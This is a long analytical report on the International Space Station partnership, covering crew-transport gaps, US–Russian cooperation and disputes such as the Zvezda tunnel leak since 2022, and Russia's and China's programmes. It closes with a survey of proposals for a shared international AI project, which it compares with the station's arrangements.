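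Russia grounded its crewed flights, and nobody else could launch people to the station. The three crew members aboard could return to Earth in their own Soyuz, but it had launched in June, and a Soyuz may normally stay docked for only about 200 days before its propulsion system becomes unreliable. If no replacement crew arrived by late December, they would have to leave the station empty for the first time since November 2000.

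Investigators found that workers had damaged a sensor on the booster while assembling the rocket. Russia launched another crew on 3 December, and the three people already on the station came home on 20 December. Hague reached the station the following March. Soyuz had kept the station occupied when the Shuttle was grounded in 2003. In 2018 there was no other crew ship, and the station stayed occupied because Russia found and fixed the fault in less than eight weeks.

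### Crew Dragon

In January 2020 Russia cut its Soyuz launches from four a year to two, as the agencies had agreed, on the assumption that Boeing or SpaceX would be flying crews by then, but neither was. The NASA Office of Inspector General had warned in November 2019 that from April the US segment would have only one astronaut, who would have little time for anything but keeping it running. Research there would fall from 1,786 hours to 143 over six months. NASA could not simply buy more Soyuz seats, because a new Soyuz took three years to build and the exemption from the payment ban would expire at the end of 2020.

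NASA had already paid Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, mainly to prevent a gap in flights. NASA's inspector general thought most of this was unnecessary, and noted that NASA had not given SpaceX a chance to make an offer, although SpaceX had quoted shorter production times. The inspector general estimated the average cost of a seat at about $55 million on SpaceX's spacecraft and $90 million on Boeing's, compared with the $86 million that NASA had last paid Russia.

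On 30 May 2020, NASA astronauts Robert Behnken and Douglas Hurley launched from Florida on the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon. They joined Chris Cassidy, who had been alone in the US segment for about six weeks. NASA would not have let Cassidy make a spacewalk without a partner, but he and Behnken made four that summer, mostly to replace old batteries. Boeing's Starliner did not carry astronauts until 2024.

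The first regular Crew Dragon mission took off on 15 November 2020 with three Americans and the Japanese astronaut Soichi Noguchi. Two docked Soyuz ships could hold only six people, which had limited the crew to six since 2009. With a four-seat Crew Dragon and a three-seat Soyuz docked, seven could live aboard. In 2013 the inspector general had reported NASA's estimate that a seventh crew member could nearly double the time spent on research.

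## The partnership during the war in Ukraine, 2022–2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four Americans, two Russians and a German were living on the station. Crew Dragon had been carrying NASA's astronauts for more than a year, so Russia could no longer keep Americans off the station by refusing them seats. But the station still relied on Russian engines to stay in orbit, and one of the Americans, Mark Vande Hei, was due to come home in a Soyuz five weeks later.

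### Threats and an announced departure

On the day of the invasion President Biden said new sanctions would "degrade their aerospace industry, including their space program". Dmitry Rogozin, who had made the trampoline remark in 2014 and now headed Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In March he stopped selling rocket engines to American companies and suggested they fly on broomsticks. Russian state media circulated a video in which cosmonauts left Vande Hei behind and detached the Russian segment. In April Rogozin said normal relations aboard the station depended on lifting sanctions.

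NASA mostly replied that work was continuing as usual. The new American export controls still allowed cooperation on the station, and Vande Hei landed in Kazakhstan on 30 March with two cosmonauts, as planned. NASA issued only one sharp public rebuke, in July, after Roscosmos published photographs of three cosmonauts aboard the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist territories in eastern Ukraine.

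On 15 July President Putin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, a deputy prime minister. Eleven days later Borisov told Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". Russia had never committed itself beyond 2024, so Borisov was only declining to extend the commitment, and he gave no date for leaving. Russia never sent the year's written notice that the 1998 agreement requires, and its officials soon told NASA that they wanted to stay until their own planned station was ready. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia would take part until 2028.

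The other partners had already agreed to operate the station through 2030. Biden announced that date in 2021, Europe and Japan accepted it in 2022, and Canada did so in 2023, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), a report on SpacePolicyOnline.

### Why neither side could leave

Russia's other joint space projects with the West broke up within weeks. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from the European launch site in French Guiana, where Soyuz rockets had flown since 2011. In March it refused to launch 36 satellites for the British company OneWeb, which switched to American and Indian rockets. ESA suspended a Mars rover mission due to leave that September on a Russian rocket, with a Russian landing craft. These breaks were expensive, especially for Europe, but either side could stop work without putting anyone in danger.

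A Russian withdrawal would have put the station at risk. Without Progress ships and their fuel, the station would have lost altitude over months or years. It would have had trouble holding its orientation much sooner, because the American gyroscopes cannot work for long without help from Russian thrusters. If the thrusters stopped, the station would eventually turn out of position and lose power and cooling.

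The Russians would also have been in trouble if the Americans had cut them off. Their segment would have lost American power and gyroscopes, and would have burned far more fuel to stay steady. They could not simply have detached their segment, because Zarya, the module between Zvezda and the American modules, belongs to the United States.

Rogozin was therefore threatening to destroy a station that his own crews lived in. Dependence is probably the main reason the threats came to nothing. It is a better explanation than it was in 2014, when NASA was also paying Russia hundreds of millions of dollars a year for seats, because those payments had stopped by 2022. Russia had another reason to stay, since its cosmonauts had no other station to go to.

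### Exchanging seats

On the day Putin dismissed Rogozin, NASA announced an agreement with Roscosmos to exchange seats. Americans would fly on Soyuz and Russians on Crew Dragon, one for one and without payment, so that each ship would carry a mixed crew. Frank Rubio flew on a Soyuz in September 2022, and Anna Kikina became the first Russian to fly on a Crew Dragon that October.

The arrangement was soon tested in December 2022, when Rubio's Soyuz sprayed its coolant into space while docked. A Russian investigation blamed a meteoroid, Byrne (2023) reported, and a NASA commentator described working "in concert with the Russian flight controllers" during the leak. The ship could still fly, but without coolant the cabin might have become dangerously hot on the way down. NASA moved Rubio's seat liner into the docked Crew Dragon so that he could leave in it in an emergency. With only two people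 aboard, the damaged Soyuz would also stay cooler. Russia sent up an empty replacement in February 2023, and Rubio and the two cosmonauts came home in it that September after 371 days in space.

In January 2026 NASA brought a four-person Dragon crew home early because one member had a medical problem. The only American left aboard was Chris Williams, who had come up on a Soyuz under the seat exchange. For about a month, until the next Dragon arrived, he looked after the US segment while two Russians looked after theirs. If Roscosmos had filled that Soyuz with Russians, nobody aboard could have run the US segment without help.

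Most of this cooperation was between controllers, engineers and crews. The heads of NASA and Roscosmos did not meet in person for more than seven years, until Dmitry Bakanov visited the United States in summer 2025, having taken over Roscosmos that year (Fortune, 2025).

### American engines and a way down

NASA reduced its dependence on Russian propulsion in steps. In June 2022 a Cygnus cargo ship fired its engine for five minutes and raised the lowest point of the station's orbit by about half a mile (0.8 kilometres). The burn was already planned when the ship arrived, three days before the invasion, so it was not a response to Rogozin. In November 2024 a Dragon made its first test burn, which lasted about 12 minutes. A Dragon with extra engines followed in 2025, and a Cygnus burn in August 2026 raised the lowest point by about five times as much as the 2022 burn.

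American ships can therefore do some of Progress's work, but only while docked. NASA could probably keep the station in orbit for a few months without new Russian deliveries. That would be much harder if Russia also stopped firing Zvezda's thrusters.

The other large step was a contract for a vehicle to bring the station down. The station weighs about 420 tonnes, and large pieces would survive the fall, so the partners have to steer it to an empty stretch of ocean. NASA had planned to use three Progress ships but later decided it needed a more powerful vehicle. In June 2024 it chose SpaceX to build one under a contract worth up to $843 million. The vehicle is a Dragon with a much larger trunk that holds extra fuel and engines. NASA will own and operate it.

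At the time of the contract, NASA aimed to launch the vehicle in 2029 and bring the station down in 2031, a schedule that Scientific American called "very tight". NASA's outside safety panel had worried for years that the station might fail before then and fall uncontrolled. The vehicle would protect against a Russian refusal to help, although Roscosmos still expects two Progress ships to take part.

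### The air leak in Zvezda

A short tunnel at the back of Zvezda, which engineers call PrK from its Russian name, leads to a docking port for Progress ships. In September 2019 controllers noticed that the station was losing more air than usual. In August 2020 the three people aboard spent a weekend in the Russian segment with hatches closed, so that controllers could look for the leak by monitoring the pressure in each module, according to a NASA update collected by Pearlman (2020) in *ISS*. That October cosmonauts released tea leaves in the tunnel and watched where they drifted.

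In March 2021 two cosmonauts drilled and sealed two cracks in the tunnel. One was 22 millimetres long and hardly wider than a human hair, according to *Cosmonauts seal air leak in Russian module of the International Space Station* on Space.com. The tunnel kept leaking, and in early 2024 the leak sped up. Joel Montalbano, NASA's station manager, said it was not affecting the crew's safety, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Leak on the International Space Station Is Growing*. The leak reached 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) of air a day that April, and in June NASA gave it the highest rating on its risk scale.

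The two agencies disagreed on the cause. In November 2024, Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's advisory committee on the station, said Russian engineers thought that small vibrations had fatigued the metal over the years. NASA's engineers, he said, suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical loads, stress left over from manufacture, and the properties of the metal.

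The cause mattered because it affected how the cracks might behave. NASA feared a catastrophic failure of the tunnel, and Roscosmos did not, according to Astronomy's *ISS crew back to normal after emergency shelter order*. Cabana said the Russians could not prove to NASA that it was safe to carry on, and the Americans could not prove to the Russians that it was unsafe.

The agencies kept the tunnel shut except when crews were loading or unloading a Progress. NASA also began closing the hatch between the Russian and US segments whenever the tunnel was open, with each crew on its own side. Shutting the tunnel permanently would have been safer, but the partners would have lost one of the four Russian docking ports.

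In June 2025 NASA delayed a private mission, Axiom 4, by about two weeks to study a new pressure reading. That July, *NASA Says ISS Air Leaks Have Stabilized as Crew-11 Prepares for Launch* reported that the leak was under control. At about the same time, a Russian official quoted in Behind the Black's *Russians* told reporters that repairs had greatly reduced the leak but not stopped it. In March 2026 Montalbano told a House committee that the leaks had stopped.

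Cabana was more cautious. His committee and its Russian counterpart, successors to the Stafford and Utkin groups that had reviewed the Mir missions, met in Houston that March. After Cabana spoke in April, SpaceNews' *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks* reported that the cause was still under investigation. According to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks* (2026), on a Ukrainian government site, the group had narrowed the possible causes to two. Both sides accepted a list of further tests but still disagreed about how serious the cracks were.

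### The repair of 5 June 2026

In the first week of June, while the crew were unloading a Progress, Roscosmos noticed that the tunnel was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day and found new places where it might be leaking. It decided to inspect the tunnel more thoroughly on Friday 5 June and make a structural repair. To reach one suspected crack, the cosmonauts would have to cut a bracket. NASA said afterwards that the method could have increased the risk to the surrounding structure.

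At about nine that morning, NASA told five of the seven people aboard to go into the docked Dragon and be ready to leave. The Americans Jessica Meir and Jack Hathaway, ESA's Sophie Adenot and the Russian Andrey Fedyaev had come up in it. The fifth was Williams, whose own seat home was in the Soyuz. The cosmonauts Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev stayed out of the Dragon to do the repair and would have left in the Soyuz. *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026), the fullest account of the day, notes that Roscosmos mentioned only "NASA astronauts" moving to the Dragon, not Fedyaev.

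About an hour and a half later, mission control told the crew that they could leave the Dragon capsule. "Our Russian colleagues have elected to perform measurements only today", the controller said, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule*. Roscosmos had put off cutting the bracket and went back to using sealant. It reported that the cosmonauts had sealed one leak and were preparing to seal a second, in the cone-shaped part of the tunnel, and that neither the crew nor the station was in danger (Ferra.ru's *Роскосмос* (2026)).

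The leak that day was about half as fast as at its worst in 2024, when NASA had not sent anyone to shelter. NASA was worried about the repair. In *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks* (Billings, 2026), Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spacecraft, said that the crew were probably not in immediate danger and that the station could easily replace the lost air. He worried that a small crack might suddenly grow, which was "unlikely but not impossible".

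It is not clear whether the order to shelter persuaded Roscosmos to stop. Billings raises the possibility that mission controllers had misunderstood each other. But the South China Morning Post (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station*, reported that the two agencies had been arguing for months about the cause of the leaks and how to repair them, so they did disagree, even if the timing was an accident.

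### Who had the right to decide

Roscosmos had the right to decide how to repair the tunnel, because under the 1998 agreements Russia controls Zvezda and certifies the safety of its own segment. NASA certifies the safety of the whole station, so it had good grounds to object, but Russia could have appealed a NASA ruling and would not have had to apply it to its own module in the meantime.

NASA's emergency powers would not have resolved the dispute either. Roscosmos was planning a repair and denied that there was an emergency. NASA would also have been trying to stop two cosmonauts, working under Moscow's direction, from cutting a bracket in a Russian module.

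NASA could decide where its own astronauts went, when to close the American hatch and when to launch its own ships. It used all three powers to protect its crew without having to win the argument about the cracks. These powers did much less to protect the station itself, because if the tunnel had failed badly, the people in the Dragon might have had to abandon the station.

The immediate dispute ended when Roscosmos chose the milder repair, which NASA said it "strongly supported", but the larger one remains unsettled. In July the agencies were still discussing what to do about the tunnel, and SpacePolicyOnline reported that they still disagreed about how dangerous it was.

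### The damaged launch pad at Baikonur

Damage to a launch pad briefly threatened Russia's part in the station. On 27 November 2025 the Soyuz carrying Williams took off safely from Baikonur, but a service platform fell into the trench below the pad and was wrecked. Russia had no other usable pad at the time for sending crews and Progress ships to the station. Unlike in 2018, NASA had its own crew ship, and the Dragon with extra engines was already docked and raising the station's orbit.

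Russia resumed cargo launches in 2026, and on 14 July a Soyuz took Kikina, Pyotr Dubrov and the American Anil Menon to the station. The next day, The Moscow Times reported that Roscosmos had finished repairing the pad. The accident did not cause a gap in crews, partly because Russia had already cut its Soyuz launches to two a year and the next one was not due for more than seven months.

### The agreement to continue until 2030

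NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, went to Baikonur for the July launch and met Bakanov. After the Soyuz docked, Bakanov announced the two countries would run the station together until 2030. In August 2025 he had said they would do so only until 2028 and then begin to bring it down, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

The two sides have not signed a document. Bakanov could not say when they would, according to *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026), a report by Zvezda, a Russian military television channel that shares its name with the station module. NASA issued no statement, but told SpacePolicyOnline that Bakanov's account "is correct". The table separates what each side has said.

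| Subject | Russian officials | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Running the station until 2030 | Announced by Bakanov on 14 July 2026 | Confirmed to a reporter |
| Exchanging seats | Will continue | Confirmed in July; in August its station manager said that renewals usually last 12 to 18 months |
| Coordinating satellites to avoid collisions | Agreed, at NASA's request | Confirmed with the rest of Bakanov's account |
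| Ending flights in late 2030 | The office of Denis Manturov, first deputy prime minister, said the two countries had worked out a joint programme | Not covered by the July confirmation |
| The leaking tunnel | Not among Bakanov's three main points | Said that the talks included a "resolution" |

The change from 2028 to 2030 may be smaller than it looks. Roscosmos has described a descent that begins in 2028 and lasts about two years, which would fit both dates if the partners keep a crew aboard while the station descends. That timetable is harder to reconcile with NASA's 2024 plan, in which the American vehicle would not launch until 2029. The partners could let drag lower the orbit before the vehicle arrives, but NASA has not publicly confirmed the Russian timetable.

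An unsigned promise is easy to break, but even a signed one would have depended on each government's budget. The 1998 agreement has no end date, so Russia remains bound by its rules unless it gives notice that it is withdrawing.

The seat exchange is also less settled than Bakanov's announcement suggested. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *NASA намерено продлить соглашение о перекрёстных полётах с «Роскосмосом»* (2026) that Dana Weigel, who manages the station for NASA, said in early August that NASA intended to renew the exchange and that flights for the coming period were agreed. If the usual terms apply, the agencies will have to renew it several more times before 2030. Later in August the European Union imposed sanctions on several leaders of Russia's space industry, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). ESA's Adenot was living on the station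 with three Russians at the time.

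## Russia's own space capability inside the partnership, and China's outside it

When Russia accepted the invitation to join the partnership in 1993, it had Mir in orbit and the unfinished core of Mir-2 on the ground. By 2026 it still launched its own crews on its own rockets, but it no longer had a station it could run alone. One reading is that the partnership kept Russian spaceflight alive through a collapse that would otherwise have ended it, and the other is that it replaced an independent Russian programme.

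### What kept Russian crews flying

Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, said in June 2000 that the state was spending 7 billion roubles a year on space, against 131 billion in 1989 at constant prices. That is a fall of about 95 percent. He also said that Russia was living on the surplus it had built up earlier (Interfax, *Russian Space Capabilities In Danger Warns Koptev*, 2000).

Foreign money covered part of the shortfall. In 1994 the Russian Space Agency received about 450 billion roubles from the Russian treasury, and NASA's contract brought in nearly 200 billion more, by the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate. By 2000 the state provided only 36 percent of the space industry's financing and foreign customers provided the rest, Koptev said in SpaceDaily's *Russian Space Industry Recovers To 1993 Levels* (2000).

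Most of this money came from sources other than the station. Yuri Semenov, who ran Energia, the company that builds Soyuz and Progress, said in 2003 that the industry had received about $4 billion from the state and more than $5 billion from customers over ten years. Launches of foreign satellites on Proton rockets brought in $2.5 billion of the commercial income, and programmes on Mir just over $1 billion (Interfax, *Russian space industry earns above USD5bn on foreign markets in 10 years*). A Proton launch cost $70 million to $90 million. Lockheed Martin, the American partner in the sales venture, kept 15 percent, and almost 100 Russian and Ukrainian suppliers shared the rest (FlightGlobal).

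The satellite launches were still partly a result of the partnership. Russia gained access to the launch market through the trade agreement of September 1993. Washington might have agreed to the launches without the station, but it negotiated the two together.

Russia's crewed flights depended more heavily on foreign money than its space industry as a whole did. Koptev said in a television debate in February 2001 that foreign visitors had paid 45 to 47 percent of the cost of running Mir since 1994, or about $1 billion (RSC Energia's *Transcript of the telecast “Good Afternoon” about Mir and ISS* (2001)). Some of these visitors were Europeans who had been buying flights to Mir before Russia joined the station, and they would probably have come even if it hadn't joined.

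The survival of Soyuz and Progress is the best evidence that the partnership sustained Russian spaceflight. The station needed both ships, so Energia had to keep building them, and NASA's purchases of Soyuz seats later helped to pay for the work. From 2016 to 2018 those seats cost an average of about $460 million a year. That was equivalent to a fifth of the Russian government's planned annual spending on its civil space programme, based on the ten-year budget in The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos 10-Year Budget Cut for Third Time*.

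Koptev also thought Russia had made a good deal. He told the television audience that Russia had contributed less than 6 percent of the station's cost, which he put at $100 billion, and was entitled to a third of its resources. Without the partnership, the core of Mir-2 might have stayed in the factory.

The evidence on engineers, whom the United States had hoped to keep at home, is weaker. About a third of the space workforce had left by early 1995. Around the beginning of 1997 Yuri Poletayev, an executive of the export company Glavkosmos, told government officials that 80 percent of engineers and workers had left (Flight International). He was asking for state help and may have exaggerated. Either way, the American money arrived too late and was too narrowly spread to hold the workforce together, though it did give work to the people who built and operated crewed spacecraft.

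Semenov went further, saying that if Russia ended its crewed programme it would have no uncrewed spacecraft either, because the foreign cooperation that came with crewed flight sustained both. The figures published with his interview don't support this. Between 1993 and 2003 the number of Russian satellites in service fell from 186 to 97, while crewed flights continued without a break.

### What Russia gave up

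Mir came down in the Pacific on 23 March 2001. Two years earlier, Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov had ordered that it stay up for three more years, although critics already doubted that Russia could pay for two stations (The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving Mir*). The government looked for private money. MirCorp, a Netherlands-based company that hoped to sell visits to Mir, invested $40 million, but keeping the station in orbit would have cost $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russians Resigned to Downing Mir*. Russian officials put the cost lower, at 1.5 to 2 billion roubles a year (roughly $50 million to $70 million), but even that was too much. By October 2000 Energia had decided to bring Mir down (RussianSpaceWeb's *Mir space staton deorbits in 2001*), and the cabinet agreed the following month.

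Koptev publicly gave safety as the reason for giving up Mir, and its control system did fail that December. But he was franker with members of parliament early in 2001, telling them that a new core module for Mir would take four or five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. With that kind of money, he said, Russia could build a new station or at least meet its commitments to the international one, "which, by the way, we don't meet too well" (SpaceNews, *Yuri Koptev and Yuri Semenov comments on ISS and Mir*). His agency had asked for 3 billion roubles that year and received 1.4 billion, according to Interfax's *Russian Space Program Only Half Budgeted For In 2001* (2001), so it could not have met those commitments and kept Mir as well.

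The new station also cost Russia more than Mir. Koptev put its cost in 2001 at 3 billion roubles, against 1.5 billion for Mir, and presented this as good news for the industry because it meant more work. But the state did not pay for all of it, and at the time the Russian company Energia was subsidising the partnership. Semenov told the same members of parliament that Energia had built the latest Progress at its own expense. The agency had paid 2.6 million of the 180 million roubles for a ship due later in the year.

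American officials have received some of the blame for Mir's end. *Mir's Heroic Death*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that NASA did not want a competitor. It says NASA refused to let MirCorp buy rockets to support Mir, and the State Department delayed the export licence for a power-generating tether by ten months. The tether would have reduced the need for supply flights. The account is partisan, and the tether would not have made up for Mir's lack of money, but NASA did openly want Mir gone.

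Energia had proposed a way to keep both. In 1996, when Zvezda was running late, it suggested that the partners begin assembly by docking the first American modules to Mir. According to Semenov, specialists on both sides studied the idea closely and the Americans chose to wait for Zvezda. If they had accepted, the international station would have grown out of a Russian one. Semenov said that one reason for keeping Mir in orbit for fifteen years was to prove that such hardware could last as long as the new station was meant to.

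Russia also built much less of its segment than it had planned. In early 2001 Semenov counted 11 planned Russian modules. Seven have flown, including the American-owned Zarya. Russia never launched the Science Power Platform, a tower of solar arrays that would have given the segment a much larger power supply of its own. It later began a replacement, the Science Power Module, which is still on the ground.

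The longest delay was to Nauka, the main Russian laboratory. It started as the backup for Zarya, and Russia planned to launch it in 2007. In 2013 engineers found contamination in its fuel system and sent it back to the factory. It reached the station in July 2021, about fourteen years late. A few hours after it docked, its engines fired without a command and turned the station out of position. For two decades Russia's right to keep its laboratories entirely for itself had little practical effect, because Russia had only small modules there.

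Poverty explains most of these losses, and Russia would have been poor outside the partnership too. But the partnership influenced how Russia spent the money it had. Other countries needed Soyuz and Progress, so there was always someone to pay for them or complain if they were late. Nobody else needed Nauka or the power platform, and those projects slipped. Russia kept the skills its partners depended on and lost ground in the ones that only Russia cared about. Something similar could happen to members of a shared AI project if the leader buys a few essential services from each of them.

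### Evidence without a second Russia

We can't know what Russia would have done outside the partnership. It might have flown paying visitors to Mir for a few more years and then stopped sending people into space, perhaps starting again when rising oil revenue in the 2000s gave the government more to spend. A small Mir-2 in the 1990s looks least likely, because Russia struggled to finish the same core module even with NASA paying part of the cost. Koptev said that the Academy of Sciences and the programme's customers had spent 1997 studying the alternatives and concluded that the international station offered crewed flight its best future, but they reached that view when there was almost no money for anything else.

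The years after 2020 come closer to a test of whether Russia's crewed programme needed foreign money, because Russia lost that money but stayed in the partnership. NASA's payments for seats ended in 2020, and the invasion of Ukraine ended most of Russia's other sales to the West. Russia kept flying crews, so the programme could continue without foreign customers, at least at half its former rate and with a station to fly to.

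Other indicators look worse. Russia made 17 orbital launches in 2024, its fewest since the early 1960s, compared with about 100 a year by the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The state space budget for 2016 to 2025 was 1.5 trillion roubles, less than half what the agency had sought. Soyuz is an improved version of a ship that first carried a crew in 1967. Its intended successor, Orel, had been in development since 2009 and had not flown by the end of 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Space Program After 2024* (2024) found that the programme was short of money, advanced machine tools and space-grade electronics, and that its workforce was shrinking. It argues that Russia now concentrates on military space and keeps crewed flight mainly for status.

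None of these figures isolates the effect of the partnership. Low launch numbers partly reflect sanctions and lost customers, and modern satellites last longer and need fewer launches to replace them. The lack of a new Russian crew ship is the most relevant evidence, because the partnership may have contributed to it directly. While NASA was buying every spare Soyuz seat, Russia had little commercial reason to replace a ship that worked. China had no such customer and was already testing its second crew ship, Mengzhou, in 2025.

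### A new station built from the old one

Russia has been planning to leave with its own modules for over a decade. Davis (2015), in *Russia Moves to Support ISS through 2024, Create New Space Station*, reported that when Russia's space agency agreed to stay until 2024, it also described how some newer Russian modules could then form a national station. By 2021 officials preferred an entirely new station built around the Science Power Module, in an orbit that would pass close to the poles and cover all of Russia. Payload's *Russia Approves New Space Station Designs* reports that this version would have an orbital inclination of 97 degrees, be deployed between 2027 and 2032 and cost about $6.6 billion.

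Scientific American's *Russia Quietly Changed Its Space Station Plans. Here’s What That Means* describes serious engineering problems with that plan. The Science Power Module had no toilet, no main computer and no gyroscopes to hold its orientation. It had only one docking port, so a cargo ship could not dock while a crew's ship was there. The Angara-A5M rocket that was to launch it had never flown, and the launch site had no pad for the rocket.

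Roscosmos has now returned to the orbit of Mir and the International Space Station for its next station. According to Energia documents obtained by the magazine, Russia will first discard the small docking module attached to Nauka and replace it with a new node module in late 2028. The Science Power Module will follow in 2029 and an airlock in 2030. The group will then separate from the old station and fly alone, steered by two modified Progress ships. Roscosmos' chief, Dmitry Bakanov, said the new orbit would help cooperation with India, which is planning its own station. Dmitry Payson, who used to work in the Russian space sector, thought this was a convenient extra justification for a decision Russia had made to save money.

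A Roscosmos representative told Sputnik that the Russian Orbital Station's modules would separate from the ISS when it had sunk to about 300 kilometres (*俄轨道站的舱段将在距地球300公里高度时脱离国际空间站*, 2026), so the timing depends on altitude rather than a set date. The chief designer has put the separation in 2030, with the complete station due by 2034 (Interfax, *Russian Orbital Station's deployment in new orbit scheduled for 2030-2034*, 2026). In October 2026 Bakanov said that Energia was building the node module, according to Vesti.ru.

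The schedule leaves little room for a delay like Nauka's. If the new modules are late, the old station will keep losing altitude, and Russia will have to separate Nauka without them or lose it. Nauka already needs repairs to a leaking cooling system. Pavel Luzin, a military and space analyst, told Scientific American that he expected at least a pause in Russian crewed flight, and that Russia had found no partners for the project.

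The plan supports both sides of the argument. Russia can consider its own station only because the partnership gave it a reason to keep building crew and cargo ships. But in 1993 Russia was operating a complete station by itself, and after three decades in the partnership it has to begin with a single laboratory taken from the shared station.

### China and the Wolf Amendment

China was never a partner. It had no crewed programme when Reagan invited the allies in 1984. When the invitation went to Russia in 1993, China's relations with Washington were poor, four years after the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science said that China hoped to join. The 1998 agreement has no procedure for admitting a new partner, so the existing partners would have had to agree to amend it, and the United States was unwilling.

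The Wolf Amendment, which Congress added to NASA's funding in April 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Its sponsor, Frank Wolf, was a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. He argued that the Chinese military ran the country's space programme and would exploit anything it learned, and he objected to China's record on human rights.

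Congress has renewed the rule in its annual spending laws ever since, and soon added an exception for activities that NASA certifies in advance as posing no risk of a damaging technology transfer and involving no officials responsible for human rights abuses. The rule covers bilateral dealings, so it does not forbid NASA from joining a multilateral project that includes China. Officials have sometimes read it more broadly than its text. In 2013 a NASA centre in California barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, then reversed the decision after Wolf himself said that the law did not require it.

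### Whether China would have built Tiangong anyway

The dates are the strongest evidence that it would have.

| Date | China's programme | China's access to the station and NASA |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Leaders approve a three-step plan: a crewed ship, a small laboratory, then a station | Not a member of the Freedom partnership |
| December 1993 | | The partners invite Russia, not China |
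| October 2003 | First Chinese astronaut reaches orbit | |
| October 2007 | | A vice minister says China hopes to join |
| April 2011 | | Wolf Amendment becomes law |
| September 2011 | Launch of Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory | |
| April 2021 to late 2022 | Assembly of the three-module Tiangong station | |

China decided to build a space station more than eighteen years before the Wolf Amendment, and Tiangong-1 was nearly ready to fly when the amendment passed. The law therefore cannot have caused the programme, and at most it removed a possible reason for China to change course.

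The effect of the earlier, less formal exclusion is harder to assess. China approved its plan before the United States invited even Russia, so its leaders were not reacting to a specific refusal, though they had little reason to expect an invitation. With an invitation in the 1990s, China might have joined as Russia did and put its first large module on the shared station. The 2007 remark shows that some officials were still interested in joining fifteen years into their own programme. But joining would not necessarily have meant giving up a national station, and by then China could increasingly afford both.

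Money is also the main reason China's experience doesn't show what Russia would have become outside the partnership. The two economies were about the same size in dollars in 1993, but by 2010 China's was about four times as large. China built its station with steadily growing budgets, while Russia was trying to save an old one with a budget that had nearly vanished.

Keeping China out of the partnership did not cut it off from Russian help. In the mid-1990s Russia, by then a member of the American-led partnership, sold China spacecraft technology and trained two Chinese astronauts near Moscow. China's Shenzhou crew ship has the same three-part layout as Soyuz. The United States could keep China off the station but could not use the 1998 agreement to stop Russia from helping China.

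Exclusion probably pushed China to develop things it might otherwise have bought or shared, such as docking systems, life support and relay satellites. Crews have lived on Tiangong without a break since June 2022. In November 2025 a crew found cracks in the window of a docked Shenzhou, apparently caused by debris. The crew due to leave went home in the newer ship, and China launched an uncrewed replacement less than three weeks after postponing the original return. Russia took about ten weeks to replace the leaking Soyuz in 2023.

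By excluding China, the United States gave up mostly knowledge and influence. NASA's engineers have argued with their Russian counterparts for years over the cracks in Zvezda, which they could do because they had data, joint committees and astronauts on board. NASA has no comparable arrangements with China. China can also now offer other countries flights to its own station, Tiangong, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for one. ESA, whose astronauts trained alongside Chinese crews in 2017, said in 2023 that it had no plans to send anyone there.

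## Proposals for a shared AI project set beside the station

Plans for a shared AI project also differ on China's role. Of four published between 2024 and 2026, one would make China an equal partner, two would let it buy a minority stake, and one would exclude it. None is government policy, and none uses the station as its main model.

### Who has cited the station

Writers on AI mostly mention the station in lists of international projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on governing AI through its hardware, discusses a "CERN for AI", a large international project to develop AI. It describes CERN, the station and ITER (a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France) as "collaborations that include cooperation among geopolitical rivals".

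Haydn Belfield, one of its co-authors, repeated the list in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) but pointed out a "serious disanalogy". The three projects are mainly scientific, whereas frontier AI has major military uses. The Pentagon did want the option of military research aboard the station, but the military uses of frontier AI are much greater.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions the station once in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, among "many other interesting analogies and metaphors". *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal, groups the station with dams as an example of shared infrastructure but prefers the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to the United Nations. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* compares AI with the superpowers' rivalry in space, not with the station that followed it.

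Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) covers 18 bodies that might inform the governance of AI, but not the station, possibly because the station's partners never set up an organisation with a voting structure. None of these writers appears to have compared the station's rules with those of an AI project, so the comparison below is this report's own.

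### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It proposes a US-led treaty body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper says its specifics are almost certainly wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the organisation does not currently plan to take the idea further. But the plan includes a draft treaty, so readers can check how its terms would work.

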